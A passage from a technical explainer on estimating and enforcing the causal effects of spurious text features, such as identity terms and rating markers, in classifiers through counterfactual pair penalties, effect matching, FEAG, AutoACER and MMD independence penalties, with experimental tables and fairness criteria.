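Nobody knows the true τ for real comments, so Bansal and Sharma built a dataset in which they could set it. They started from online comments that people had labelled toxic (Y = 1) or not, and trained a classifier to predict the label, which it did with about 78% accuracy. They set Z equal to this prediction, then flipped it in 1%, 5% or 10% of comments, which determined the overlap. They put the word "Treated" or "Untreated" at the start of each comment to show the value of Z. They then drew a new label that was 1 with probability (1 − τ)Y + τZ, so switching Z from 0 to 1 raises this probability by τ.

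The table gives the errors, multiplied by 100, for a true effect of 0.50. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT.

| Model | Overlap | Direct | Doubly robust with fitted propensities | Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1% | 20.36 | 47.28 | 1.42 |
| BERT | 5% | 17.42 | 31.41 | 1.53 |
| BERT | 10% | 11.59 | 13.16 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 1% | 16.95 | 61.88 | 15.62 |
| DistilBERT | 5% | 11.07 | 36.11 | 1.50 |
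| DistilBERT | 10% | 7.51 | 17.09 | 2.73 |

Correcting with fitted propensities made the estimate less accurate than no correction in every row. An error of 61.88 means that at least one run estimated an effect that was negative or above 1, and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The Riesz estimator was the most accurate in every row, but with DistilBERT at 1% overlap it was hardly better than the direct estimate. It was also less consistently the most accurate for small effects. With a true effect of 0.10 and 5% overlap, the direct estimate from BERT was off by 1.80 and the Riesz estimate by 2.61.

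The reported error of 1.42 probably understates how far off the method typically is. Bansal and Sharma ran each experiment three times and report a spread of ±3.37, which is too large for three absolute errors that average 1.42. The errors were probably in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, so a single run could easily be off by several points. The test was also favourable to the method, because the text contained the confounder and changing one word at the start produced a perfect counterfactual.

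### When hidden confounding does no harm

Better weights can't help if the data don't determine the effect in the first place. Kumar and colleagues prove that in one common situation they do, even with hidden confounding. Suppose that the labels depend on the input alone, as when annotators see only the text, and that someone can sample inputs with Z set by intervention. Then

P(Y | do(Z = z)) = Σₓ P(Y | X = x) P(X = x | do(Z = z)).

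An unrecorded factor may influence both Z and the rest of the text, but that factor and Z affect the label only through the text. Setting Z therefore changes which texts occur but not how they are labelled. The formula gives the same positive rate with and without the badge, as adjusting for praise did, and it doesn't matter why the website awarded the badges.

The formula is still hard to use in practice. It requires P(Y | X = x) for every text that the intervention produces, including texts that rarely or never occur in the data, such as praising reviews without a badge. Applying it with a fitted model also means running that model on both versions of each text, which is the same as the direct estimate. The proof shows that the correct effect can be determined from the data, but a model that has learned the shortcut will still estimate it incorrectly.

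Kumar and colleagues also prove that the effect is identifiable when the recorded attributes include all those that affect the label and any other cause of the label is unrelated to these attributes. Adjusting for the other attributes is then enough, and nobody has to know beforehand which ones are spurious. The researchers give a counterexample in which a hidden factor influences both Z and the label without passing through the text. This could happen if a doctor's diagnosis drew on an examination that the written note doesn't mention. They also say their method has no guarantee for anti-causal data, where the label produces the input.

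They tested the counterexample on 1,000 artificial sentences. Each sentence contained three words for an attribute that affects the label (fruits or flowers) and three for film genre, whose true effect on the label is 0 (such as "horror" and "gore" or "comedy" and "romance"). A third attribute, the confounder, strongly affected the label and matched the genre in a fraction κ of cases. The test had two versions, and the sentences included words for the confounder, such as "good" or "bad", in only one of them.

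| Share of agreement κ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder in the text, direct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Confounder in the text, Riesz | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Confounder hidden, direct | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Confounder hidden, Riesz | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When the confounder is in the text, the table's errors at κ = 0.99 arise because genre and the confounder disagree in only about ten sentences, so more data would reduce them. More data would not help when the confounder is hidden, because the estimators accurately measured genre's association with the label, not its effect. The confounder raises the chance of a positive label by 0.69 under the probabilities that Kumar and colleagues used to generate the labels. A perfect regression on the visible words would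 therefore attribute an effect of (2κ − 1) × 0.69 to genre, which is 0.68 at κ = 0.99.

The estimates for the fruit and flower words stayed close to their true value of 0.29 throughout. From κ = 0.8 upwards, both estimators therefore rank the spurious attribute above the genuine one, which violates the correct-ranking condition in Kumar and colleagues' theorem. The "Riesz" estimates in this table leave out the correction term because it made the estimates worse on these artificial sentences. The network still learns the weights alongside g, but the final estimate is just the difference between predictions.

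### Looking for annotator bias

An estimate of τ describes the recorded labels, so Bansal and Sharma could interpret high values for "gay" and "black" as possible signs of annotator bias. Raw frequencies would have been a poor guide, as the following words from their data show.

| Word | Share of comments with the word labelled toxic | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 66% | 22.3 |
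| black | 69% | 12.9 |
| white | 67% | 9.9 |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 |
| guys | 58% | 0.1 |

The first four have nearly the same share of toxic comments, yet their estimated effects differ almost fourfold. "Guys" appears in toxic comments more often than not, but according to the estimate, this is due entirely to the surrounding words.

These estimates can also depend on which comments are in the sample. Kumar and colleagues estimated the effect of racial identity terms in the same collection of comments while varying which comments they kept. When the racial attribute agreed with the toxicity label in half of the sample, the Riesz estimate was 0.06. When it agreed in 99%, the estimate was 0.27, although the comments' labels had not changed. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) identifies another source of error. The calculation uses a numerical representation of the rest of the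 text, and if that representation omits relevant context, the estimate for the word will include the effect of the missing context. Showing annotators the same comment with only the identity term changed would be a more direct test of annotator bias.

### Using an estimate that may be wrong

An estimate may be unreliable if a few examples have large weights or if different estimators disagree. For film reviews containing a rating of 7, 8 or 9, Bansal and Sharma used BERT to estimate the rating's effect on the label and got 0.72 (direct), 0.53 (Riesz) and 0.45 (fitted propensities). The true effect is unknown, and these estimates differ too much to justify quoting any one of them to two decimal places.

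When overlap is poor, reporting bounds may be more honest than reporting a single number. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines an estimate for the cases with adequate overlap with the lowest and highest possible effects for the rest. Suppose the effect is 0.10 among 95% of reviews, and the other 5% always have a badge and are positive 80% of the time. Without badges, anywhere from none to all of that 5% might have been positive, so their effect lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and the overall effect between 0.085 and 0.135. If half of the reviews always had a badge, the same calculation would give −0.05 to 0.45, so the effect could be negative or positive. These bounds account for missing comparisons but not for hidden confounding, which can also bias the estimate for the cases with adequate overlap.

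Another option is to train with several values of τ from the plausible range and see whether the choice matters. Kumar and colleagues deliberately supplied effects above 0.5 for attributes whose true or expected effect was zero, and found that accuracy and reliance on the attribute changed little. This is less reassuring than it seems, because their penalty, as printed, subtracts the same target whether the edit adds the feature or removes it. If half the edits add it and half remove it, the penalty favours an effect of zero whatever the target. A penalty that accounted for the direction of the edit would pass more of the error in τ on to the model.

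Knowledge of the task is sometimes better than an estimate. If annotators were told to ignore badges, and spot checks confirm that they did, zero is a better target than an estimate of 0.2 based on ten reviews.

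## Penalties computed on counterfactual pairs

Once a developer has counterfactual pairs and a target, either zero or an estimate of τ, they can enforce the target directly during training. This requires only a small change to ordinary training, but what the model learns depends on several details of the penalty.

### One training step

1. Draw a batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Fetch a counterfactual example for each input, or generate one by rule. If Z has many possible values, pick one of the others at random.
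3. Run the model on both members of each pair.
4. Compute the ordinary loss on the original inputs.
5. Compute the penalty from the pairs of outputs, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss.
6. Update the model's weights using the gradient of this total, which depends on both outputs of each pair.

Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation. A slow editor such as a language model can edit the texts before training, so step 2 only looks up a stored text. Inputs with no counterfactual example, such as comments that mention no identity group, contribute only to the ordinary loss.

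The pair penalty pulls the two outputs together:

average loss + λ × average of |f(X(1)) − f(X(0))|.

The effect-matching penalty pulls the difference between them towards τ:

average loss + λ × average of (f(X(1)) − f(X(0)) − τ)².

The second formula must subtract the output for the text without the feature from the output for the text with it, whichever text is the original.

### Details that change what the model learns

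**Logits or probabilities.** Before a classifier outputs a probability p, it computes a logit, which equals log(p/(1 − p)) and can be any number. If a badge raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, the logit rises by 1.65. The same 0.04 increase from 0.50 to 0.54 raises the logit by only 0.16. A penalty on logits therefore still constrains a confident model, while a penalty on probabilities barely does. Effect matching has to use probabilities, because τ is a difference between probabilities.

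However, a model can halve a penalty on logits by halving every logit, which changes none of its decisions. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* as a defence against images that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier. For comparison, they also paired the logits of unrelated, unaltered images. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this worked unexpectedly well and led to a method that penalises large logits. Some of the benefit of logit pairing may therefore come from smaller logits, not from agreement within pairs. Counting how many decisions change within pairs is a useful check, since shrinking the logits doesn't affect that count.

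**Absolute or squared difference.** Suppose that after ordinary training the badge changes the output by 0.3, and that moving this effect to d would add (d − 0.3)²/2 to the ordinary loss. The table gives the d that minimises the ordinary loss plus the penalty when the target effect is zero.

| λ | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
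| 10 | 0.01 | 0 |

The absolute penalty removes the response completely once λ is large enough. The squared penalty weakens as the response shrinks, so it never quite removes the response.

The penalty can be applied to each pair or to the average response over the batch. If the badge raises one output by 0.3 and lowers another by 0.3, a penalty on the average is zero, while a squared penalty on each pair is 0.09. In general, the average squared distance of the responses from τ equals the squared distance of their average from τ plus their variance. Penalising each pair therefore discourages any variation in the response between contexts.

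A per-pair penalty is right for a feature that should never matter, but wrong for one whose effect depends on the context. In the earlier example of ratings in film reviews, the ideal model receives a per-pair penalty of 0.04. Averaging over a batch of 32 pairs before squaring reduces this to about 0.001, but lets opposite errors cancel.

Published values of the penalty strength λ range from 0.05 to 1,000, but they aren't comparable because the penalties measure different quantities. Accuracy on ordinary validation data is a poor guide to choosing λ, since a shortcut that works on the training data works on the validation data too. Kumar and colleagues still chose λ that way in their main comparison, because they assumed that nobody knew which attribute was spurious. In a second comparison, they dropped this assumption and used a score that rises with accuracy, both on examples where the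 shortcut works and on examples where it fails, and falls as the model responds more to the spurious attribute.

### Logit pairing for identity terms

Garg and colleagues applied the pair penalty to the toxicity problem described earlier, where a classifier scored "Some people are gay" as 98% likely to be toxic. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalises the absolute difference between the logits of a comment and of the same comment with different identity terms. They trained small neural networks on Wikipedia comments using 35 identity terms, held out 12 more for testing, and measured fairness on short comments from a different forum.

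The table shows how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed, on average, when one identity term replaced another.

| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments, unseen terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Counterfactual examples added to the data | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.078 |
| Pair penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.084 |
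| Pair penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |

The penalty almost eliminated the difference for the terms used in training, without making the classifier worse at ranking toxic Wikipedia comments above non-toxic ones. But it helped little with unseen terms, so a developer has to list every term that matters.

With λ = 5, the model scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.14. Garg and colleagues also replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, which makes the two sentences identical. The model trained this way scored both at 0.61, evidently because it had learned to associate the placeholder with toxicity.

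The penalty made the model miss more toxic comments that mention identity groups. The model with λ = 5 missed 83 of these comments that the ordinarily trained model classified correctly, and it correctly classified 20 that the ordinary model missed. Garg and colleagues judged that 27 of the 83 were toxic because of the particular group mentioned, so the model should not have been pushed to give the same output when the group was changed. Such asymmetric pairs don't explain the other 56 errors.

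The attempt to protect such comments by applying the penalty only to non-toxic ones failed. With λ = 1, the average difference on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. The network stores a vector for each word, and it had reduced the penalty by making the identity terms nearly interchangeable, which affects every comment that contains them. The average similarity between their vectors (where 1 means that two vectors point the same way) was 0.25 after ordinary training. With λ = 5 it rose to 0.87, or 0.81 when the penalty covered only non-toxic comments. Exempting some pairs from a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep responding to the feature in those pairs.

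The number of counterfactual examples per input also matters. Garg and colleagues drew one at random for each comment at each step. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) instead sums the differences over all of an input's counterfactual examples. Under the formula as printed, a comment with 20 acceptable substitutions can count 20 times as much as one with a single substitution.

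### Why adding the pairs to the data is weaker

An alternative to the penalty is to add each counterfactual example to the training data with the original label. In Garg and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the difference on non-toxic comments only slightly, from 0.140 to 0.127, and increased it on artificial non-toxic sentences from 0.180 to 0.226.

Kannan and colleagues explain that when a classifier trains on an altered photograph of a cat with the label "cat", nothing in the loss connects that photograph to the original.

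For squared error, simple algebra shows how much pressure towards agreement the added examples do create. If a and b are the model's outputs on a pair with label y, then

[(a − y)² + (b − y)²]/2 = ((a + b)/2 − y)² + (a − b)²/4.

The last term is a squared pair penalty, so adding the examples has the same effect as applying that penalty at a fixed strength of 1/4. The strength of a separate penalty can be set to any value.

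When a feature has many values, adding one counterfactual copy of each example may also fail to remove the feature's correlation with the label. Suppose there are 35 identity terms with 100 comments each, and that 66% of the comments with one term are toxic, compared with 10% for every other term. Each comment gets one copy with the same label and a different, randomly chosen term. The first term now appears in its 100 original comments, of which 66 are toxic, and in about 100 copies of other comments, of which about 10 are toxic. Its toxic share is now about 38%, compared with about 11% for each other term. The gap has fallen from 56 percentage points to about 27, so the term still predicts toxicity. Drawing new copies for each pass through the data wouldn't change these shares on average. By contrast, a pair penalty with the same random replacements reaches zero only when the model's outputs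 agree on every pair drawn.

The penalty also has theoretical support. In *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) proved that in linear regression, penalising disagreement between an input and its altered version makes better use of limited data than simply training on both. The penalty also had an advantage in their analysis of alterations that change the correct label, and in an experiment on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) where both methods used the same data and network. This work concerns altered training data in general, not edits to a suspected shortcut.

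### Matching an estimated effect

Effect matching replaces the target of zero with τ, so its usefulness depends on how accurately τ is estimated. If a model's output rises by 0.3 when a review has a badge, and the correct target is 0, the penalty is (0.3 − 0)² × λ = 0.09λ, and training reduces the model's response to the badge.

Now suppose the developer uses the raw gap of 0.48, which comes entirely from confounding. The penalty is (0.3 − 0.48)² × λ = 0.0324λ, and training pushes the model's response to the badge up from 0.3 towards 0.48. A model that correctly ignored the badge would have a penalty of 0.2304λ, about seven times as much. A bad estimate can therefore make the penalty encourage the shortcut, and a larger λ strengthens this effect.

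Kancheti and colleagues avoid estimating τ by taking the target from an expert. Their method, CREDO (Causal REgularization using Domain priOrs), is designed for tables of numbers, where a feature can change by a small amount. It compares the slope of the model's output with the slope the expert expects, and penalises the difference once it exceeds a tolerance ε:

max(0, |slope of f − expected slope| − ε).

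This method needs no counterfactual examples when the target is a direct effect, because it computes the slope by differentiation, which training already uses. For a total effect, it also needs equations describing how the feature changes the other inputs.

On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the expected effect of race was zero. With λ = 5, the error in the learned effect of being African American fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and test accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. Accuracy fell more on Boston house prices, where matching the expected effects of crime, pollution and number of rooms lowered it from 88.2% to 85.3%.

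If the expert knows only the shape of an effect, such as "rising", the method chooses the exact curve by validation accuracy, so the association in the data can influence the target again. If a feature is only ever 0 or 1, the model's slope can be flat at both values while its output still jumps between them. The same problem applies to words, since a text either contains a badge or doesn't.

### FEAG: enforcing the effect through new labels

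Bansal and Sharma propose the effect-matching penalty for text, but all their reported training results come from Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG), which they chose because it scales better and is easier to optimise. FEAG creates a counterfactual example of each input, gives it a label that reflects the estimated effect, and adds it to the training data with weight λ.

For a positive τ, the labelling rule works as follows:

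- When the edit adds the feature, positive labels stay positive, and a random fraction τ/P(Y = 0 | Z = 0) of the negative labels become positive.
- When the edit removes the feature, negative labels stay negative, and a random fraction τ/P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) of the positive labels become negative.

Each edit then changes the positive rate by exactly τ. The paper prints the first denominator in both cases, which is correct only if the two probabilities are equal.

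In the badge data, 74% of the reviews with a badge are positive, compared with 26% of those without. With τ = 0.2, the rule raises the positive rate of the newly badged copies to 46% and lowers that of the newly unbadged copies to 54%. If originals and copies count equally, 60% of all texts with a badge are positive and 40% of those without, a gap equal to τ. If τ is instead the confounded estimate of 0.48, the method leaves the gap at its original 0.48.

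Bansal and Sharma gave the copies a weight of only 0.1, which leaves most of the original association in place. If equal numbers of texts have and lack the feature and the original gap is G, the gap in the weighted data is

[(1 − λ)G + 2λτ]/(1 + λ).

For the badge data with τ = 0 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.39, compared with 0.48 before.

They tested FEAG with BERT on three datasets. The first contains IMDB film reviews, with ratings of 7, 8 or 9 replaced by a marker and ratings of 2, 3 or 4 deleted. The second is the partly artificial set of comments described earlier, with a true effect of 0.50. The third contains real comments, selected so that the word "kill" correlated more strongly with toxicity. Each cell gives total accuracy followed by average group accuracy, in percent.

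| Data | Ordinary training | FEAG, estimated effect | FEAG, zero effect | Feature deleted from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 88.98 / 56.25 | 89.38 / 63.36 | 89.33 / 68.00 | 78.71 / 76.83 |
| Artificial effect | 87.77 / 51.00 | 87.62 / 52.39 | 87.01 / 51.95 | 82.80 / 61.23 |
| "Kill" | 79.38 / 65.24 | 79.66 / 66.25 | 78.87 / 65.88 | 78.40 / 66.02 |

On IMDB, both versions of FEAG improved average group accuracy without lowering total accuracy. The version with a target of zero had the higher group accuracy, mainly because it correctly classified 33% of the negative reviews with a high rating, compared with 15% for the version that used the estimated effect and 6% for ordinary training.

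The labelling rule may explain why the estimated effect did worse than the zero target, which never changes a label. The estimate was 0.53, and about 90% of reviews with a high rating are positive, so the rule relabels about 58% of these positive reviews as negative when it deletes the rating. It selects them at random, however enthusiastic the text, although the rating should matter only where the words are ambiguous.

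Deleting the rating gave much higher average group accuracy than either version, and so did two methods that give more weight to the rare groups, but their total accuracy was 7 to 12 points below FEAG's. FEAG is therefore a compromise that keeps most of the rating's benefit on data like the training set. This is consistent with the low weight on the copies. By the formula above, the gap in positive rates between reviews with and without a high rating falls only from about 0.80 to 0.65 with a zero target, and to 0.75 with the estimated effect.

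The artificial data are the fairest test of effect matching, because the true effect is known and the estimate was off by less than two points. But average group accuracy rose by only 1.4 points, and the model still misclassified more than 90% of the examples that broke the association, because training gave the estimate too little weight for its accuracy to help much.

Bansal and Sharma also ran FEAG with targets from the less reliable propensity-based estimator, whose error on the artificial data averaged 31 points. The resulting model followed the marker in every case, so its average group accuracy was exactly 50%. On IMDB, however, the same estimator's target of about 0.45 gave 71.21%, higher than the accuracy with a target of 0 or 0.53, so group accuracy didn't change steadily with the target. With three runs per setting and only about one review in ten breaking the association, some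 of these differences may be due to chance.

### AutoACER: a penalty for every attribute

Kumar and colleagues' method, AutoACER, penalises several attributes at once. It estimates each attribute's effect on the label, rounds the estimate to a nearby value such as 0.1 or 0.3, and adds to the loss

λ × Σ (output on the original − output on the counterfactual example − estimated effect)²,

where the sum runs over the attributes. Nobody has to say in advance which of them are spurious.

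They tested AutoACER on three main datasets while varying how closely the spurious attribute followed the label or a cause of the label:

- **Artificial sentences.** These are the sentences of fruit, flower and film-genre words described earlier, in the version where the confounder is hidden and the effect can't be identified. Film genre is the spurious attribute.
- **Handwritten digits.** The images show a 3 or a 4 in one of two colours. The label depends on whether digit and colour match, and the spurious attribute is whether the image is rotated by 90 degrees.
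- **Tweets.** The task is to recognise positive or negative sentiment, and dialect stands in for the author's race, the spurious attribute. GPT-3.5 rewrote each tweet in the other dialect.

The comparison included ordinary training and two methods that use no counterfactual examples. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to examples that an initial model gets wrong, and invariant risk minimisation looks for associations that hold across several subsets of the data. A fourth method, from Mouli and Ribeiro, tries to detect the spurious attributes and then adds counterfactual examples for them to the training data.

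On the artificial sentences, AutoACER had the best average group accuracy at every strength of association, and its output changed least when the genre changed. On the digits, most methods were about equally accurate, but AutoACER's output changed much less with rotation. The competing detection method did not identify rotation as spurious at any strength of association, so it did not correct for it.

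On the tweets, the detection method correctly identified race, and adding the rewritten tweets gave the highest average group accuracy. However, the resulting model's output changed more with race than an ordinarily trained model's did. AutoACER's output changed least with race, but its accuracy was only similar to that of ordinary training.

Kumar and colleagues tested why adding the rewrites raised accuracy. The gain disappeared when they halved the original data before adding the rewrites, to keep the total the same, but remained when they kept all the data and used a random half in each pass. The results suggest that the rewrites helped because they were additional texts. The number of training updates wasn't the main cause. Combining the rewrites with the penalty kept the accuracy gain and reduced reliance on race below that of ordinary training.

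The measure of reliance has a weakness here, because it depends on the same kind of rewrites that the penalty used. In the published examples, GPT-3.5 changed the dialect but also added capitals and punctuation, and in one case a hashtag. A model can score well by learning to ignore all these changes together.

Colour in the digit images raises the same difficulty as negation did earlier. Changing the colour always flips the label, but in opposite directions for 3s and 4s. Because the two digits are about equally common, the average effect of colour is close to zero, like that of rotation. A per-pair penalty with this average as its target would discourage the model from using colour, which it needs to predict the label. Kumar and colleagues report estimated effects on this dataset only for rotation.

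### How far the ranking theorem reaches

As mentioned earlier, Kumar and colleagues proved that AutoACER needs only a correct ranking of the estimated effects to choose the right classifier. The theorem assumes a linear classifier whose input is a frozen set of numbers, each belonging to exactly one attribute. It also replaces the penalty. Instead of comparing outputs on pairs, it penalises the size of each attribute's weights, divided by the attribute's estimated effect:

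Σ ‖wₐ‖/|τ̂ₐ|,

where wₐ stands for the weights on attribute a and τ̂ₐ for its estimated effect.

Suppose a genuine attribute has an estimated effect of 0.5 and a spurious attribute has an estimated effect of 0.2, though its true effect is 0. The weight vector must have length 1. A classifier that uses only the genuine attribute has a penalty of 1/0.5 = 2. A classifier with a weight of 0.8 on the genuine attribute and 0.6 on the spurious one has a penalty of 0.8/0.5 + 0.6/0.2 = 4.6. If λ is large enough, this difference outweighs whatever the spurious attribute adds to the fit, so the classifier that uses only the genuine attribute has the lowest total loss despite the error in the spurious attribute's estimated effect.

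The estimates must still rank the genuine attribute above the spurious one. On the artificial sentences with the strongest association, they were 0.29 for the genuine attribute and 0.70 for the spurious one. With these estimates, the penalty is 3.4 for a classifier that uses only the genuine attribute and 1.4 for one that uses only the spurious one.

With more attributes, the theorem shows only that the best classifier without spurious attributes has a lower total loss than the best-fitting classifier that uses all attributes. Ranking the genuine attributes above the spurious ones may not be enough to guarantee even this. With K genuine and J spurious attributes, the intuitive form of the condition requires each genuine estimate to exceed each spurious one by a factor of (K/J)η. Here η is the extra weight a genuine attribute receives when the spurious ones are removed, relative to the weight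 of the spurious attribute in the classifier that uses all attributes. With four genuine attributes, one spurious attribute and η = 0.5, the factor is 2. Estimates of 0.3 for a genuine attribute and 0.2 for the spurious one would be in the right order but wouldn't satisfy the condition.

The assumptions also differ from practice. In the tweet experiment, BERT's representation changed during training, and Bansal and Sharma cite evidence that spurious features are closely entangled with the rest of a sentence's representation. More importantly, the penalty in the experiments doesn't depend on how the estimates rank. If the estimate for a spurious attribute is 0.2, a correctly signed effect-matching penalty is lowest when the model responds to that attribute by 0.2, whatever the other estimates are.

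The theorem therefore can't explain why AutoACER did well on the artificial sentences when the ranking was wrong, or why the response to genre stayed near zero when Kumar and colleagues set its target to 1. As noted earlier, the printed penalty ignores the direction of the edit, and this flaw offers a simpler explanation. Let d be the amount by which adding the feature changes the output. The penalty is then (d − τ)² for originals that have the feature and (−d − τ)² for originals that lack it. With equal numbers of each, the average is d² + τ², which is lowest at d = 0 for any τ.

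If the experiments followed the printed formula, AutoACER in effect applied a squared pair penalty with a target of zero. In that case, its results are good evidence for the pair penalty, but they don't show whether a model can learn a non-zero effect from such a penalty.

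## Penalties for data without counterfactual pairs

A pair penalty needs two versions of each input, and for many features the second is hard to make. However, many datasets record Z itself, or a stand-in such as the star rating that accompanies a review. An independence penalty uses this record and grows with the statistical dependence between the model's output and Z, so it doesn't need pairs. Veitch and colleagues showed that the form of independence to enforce depends on how the data arose.

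### Dividing the input into three parts

The derivation divides the input X into three parts according to their causal relations with Z and Y. Only the proof uses these parts, so they don't have to be identified in real text. In one example, Y is whether shoppers vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment.

- X_free is the part that Z does not influence, such as facts about a shoe's size. It may influence Y.
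- X_inert is the part that does not influence Y, such as wording that varies with sentiment but makes the review no more useful.
- X_both is the part that Z influences and that influences Y. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which shoppers find more helpful.

In anti-causal data, the label affects the text rather than the text affecting the label. Suppose Y is a film's star rating and Z is its genre. If Adam Sandler tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, his name belongs to X_both, because rating and genre together influence whether his name appears in the text.

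Veitch and colleagues prove that, for any discrete Z, a model f is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output is a function of X_free alone. So if f is counterfactually invariant, any independence between X_free and Z must also hold between f(X) and Z.

### Reading the independence off the graph

Two variables in a causal graph can be associated when a path of arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. If a variable on the path is a common cause or an intermediate step, holding it fixed blocks the path. A collider, which is a variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it, blocks the path unless we hold fixed the collider or something it influences.

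**Causal-direction data with confounding.** Suppose an unrecorded variable U causes both Z and Y. The paths from X_free to Z are then X_free → Y ← U → Z and X_free → Y ← X_both ← Z. Y is a collider on both paths, so they are blocked unless we condition on Y. An invariant model depends only on X_free, so it must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z.

In **anti-causal data**, every path from X_free to Z first goes back to the label Y, as in X_free ← Y ← U → Z. Holding Y fixed blocks all of these paths, so an invariant model must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This is true whether Y and Z are associated through confounding or selection.

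**Causal-direction data with selection.** Suppose a case enters the data only if S = 1, where S depends on Y and Z. The path X_free → Y → S ← Z is open because S is a collider and every case in the data has S = 1. Holding Y fixed blocks this path, which again gives f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. But holding Y fixed would open the two paths in the confounded case, so this result also requires that Y and Z have no common cause and that X_both add nothing to the prediction of Y once X_free and Z are known. Veitch and colleagues call an association that meets the last condition "purely spurious".

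Three variations on the badge data show the difference. In each, half the reviews praise the film and half have a badge. The model outputs 1 if the text praises the film and 0 otherwise, so it is invariant to the badge.

1. Two websites publish the reviews, and praise is equally common on both. One puts a badge on everything and has lenient annotators, who label 90% of praising reviews and 50% of the others positive. The other website uses no badges, and its annotators label 50% and 10% positive.
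2. Badges are random and annotators ignore them, labelling 80% of praising reviews and 20% of the others positive. An archivist then keeps 90% of the reviews whose label matches the badge (a badge and a positive label, or neither) and 10% of the rest.
3. The label is the author's own opinion, which the text expresses correctly 80% of the time. The website gives badges to 90% of the authors who liked the film and 10% of those who did not.

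| Data | Gap in average output, badge minus no badge | Same gap among reviews with the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction, confounding by website | 0 | −0.19 |
| Causal direction, selection by label | 0.48 | 0 |
| Anti-causal | 0.48 | 0 |

The −0.19 in the top row arises because a positive label can result from either praise or the website's leniency. Among positive reviews, 83% praise the film on the strict website, where little else leads to a positive label, compared with 64% on the lenient one.

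### Turning independence into a penalty

Training needs a number that is zero when two groups of outputs have the same distribution and grows as the distributions separate. Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k(a, b), a measure of similarity between two outputs. The usual Gaussian kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. If u and u′ are independent draws from a distribution P, and v and v′ are independent draws from Q, then

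MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(u, u′)] + E[k(v, v′)] − 2E[k(u, v)].

This is the average similarity within each group minus the average similarity between groups. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if P and Q are identical.

The width σ determines which differences MMD² measures. In an earlier example, a model scored every review 0.5 without badges, but with badges it scored half of them 0.9 and half 0.1. The averages are equal, so the scores differ only in spread. With σ = 0.4, MMD² is 0.35. With σ = 10, it is about 0.000002, because a kernel much wider than the range of the outputs compares little except their averages. Veitch and colleagues used a width of 10, but they applied the kernel to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, which cover a wider range than the probabilities.

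For a binary label and feature, the two penalties are:

- Marginal: MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1)).
- Conditional: MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1)).

At each training step, the program groups the outputs in the batch by Z, or by Z and Y, computes the penalty, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the ordinary loss. Adversarial training is an alternative to MMD, in which a second network learns to predict Z from the model's output while the model learns to make those predictions fail.

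The conditional penalty needs enough examples in every combination of label and feature. By the counts given earlier, only about 1% of MNLI's training pairs are neutral and contain negation. A batch of 1,024, the size Veitch and colleagues used, would hold about ten such pairs, and a batch of 32 would usually hold none.

### Two fairness criteria

Researchers in algorithmic fairness already had names for both kinds of independence. If Z is a protected attribute such as sex, f(X) ⊥ Z is demographic parity, which requires a lender, for example, to approve the same share of men as of women. The condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y is equalised odds. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same share of men as of women, and likewise among those who would not. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision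 if the attribute had been different.

When the label is binary and its rate differs between groups, demographic parity and equalised odds conflict. Under equalised odds,

P(f | Z = z) = P(f | Y = 1) P(Y = 1 | Z = z) + P(f | Y = 0) P(Y = 0 | Z = z).

Demographic parity requires P(f | Z = z) to be the same for every z. Since P(Y = 1 | Z = z) varies, this is possible only if P(f | Y = 1) = P(f | Y = 0). The output then carries no information about the label, so enforcing both criteria as a precaution would make the model useless for predicting it.

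A counterfactually fair model satisfies demographic parity in confounded causal-direction data and equalised odds in anti-causal data. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be the basic notion, with the causal graph determining which of the other two criteria to enforce, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound. Meeting either criterion also doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. A lender could meet one and still decide some cases differently because of the applicant's sex.

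### Stress tests on Amazon reviews

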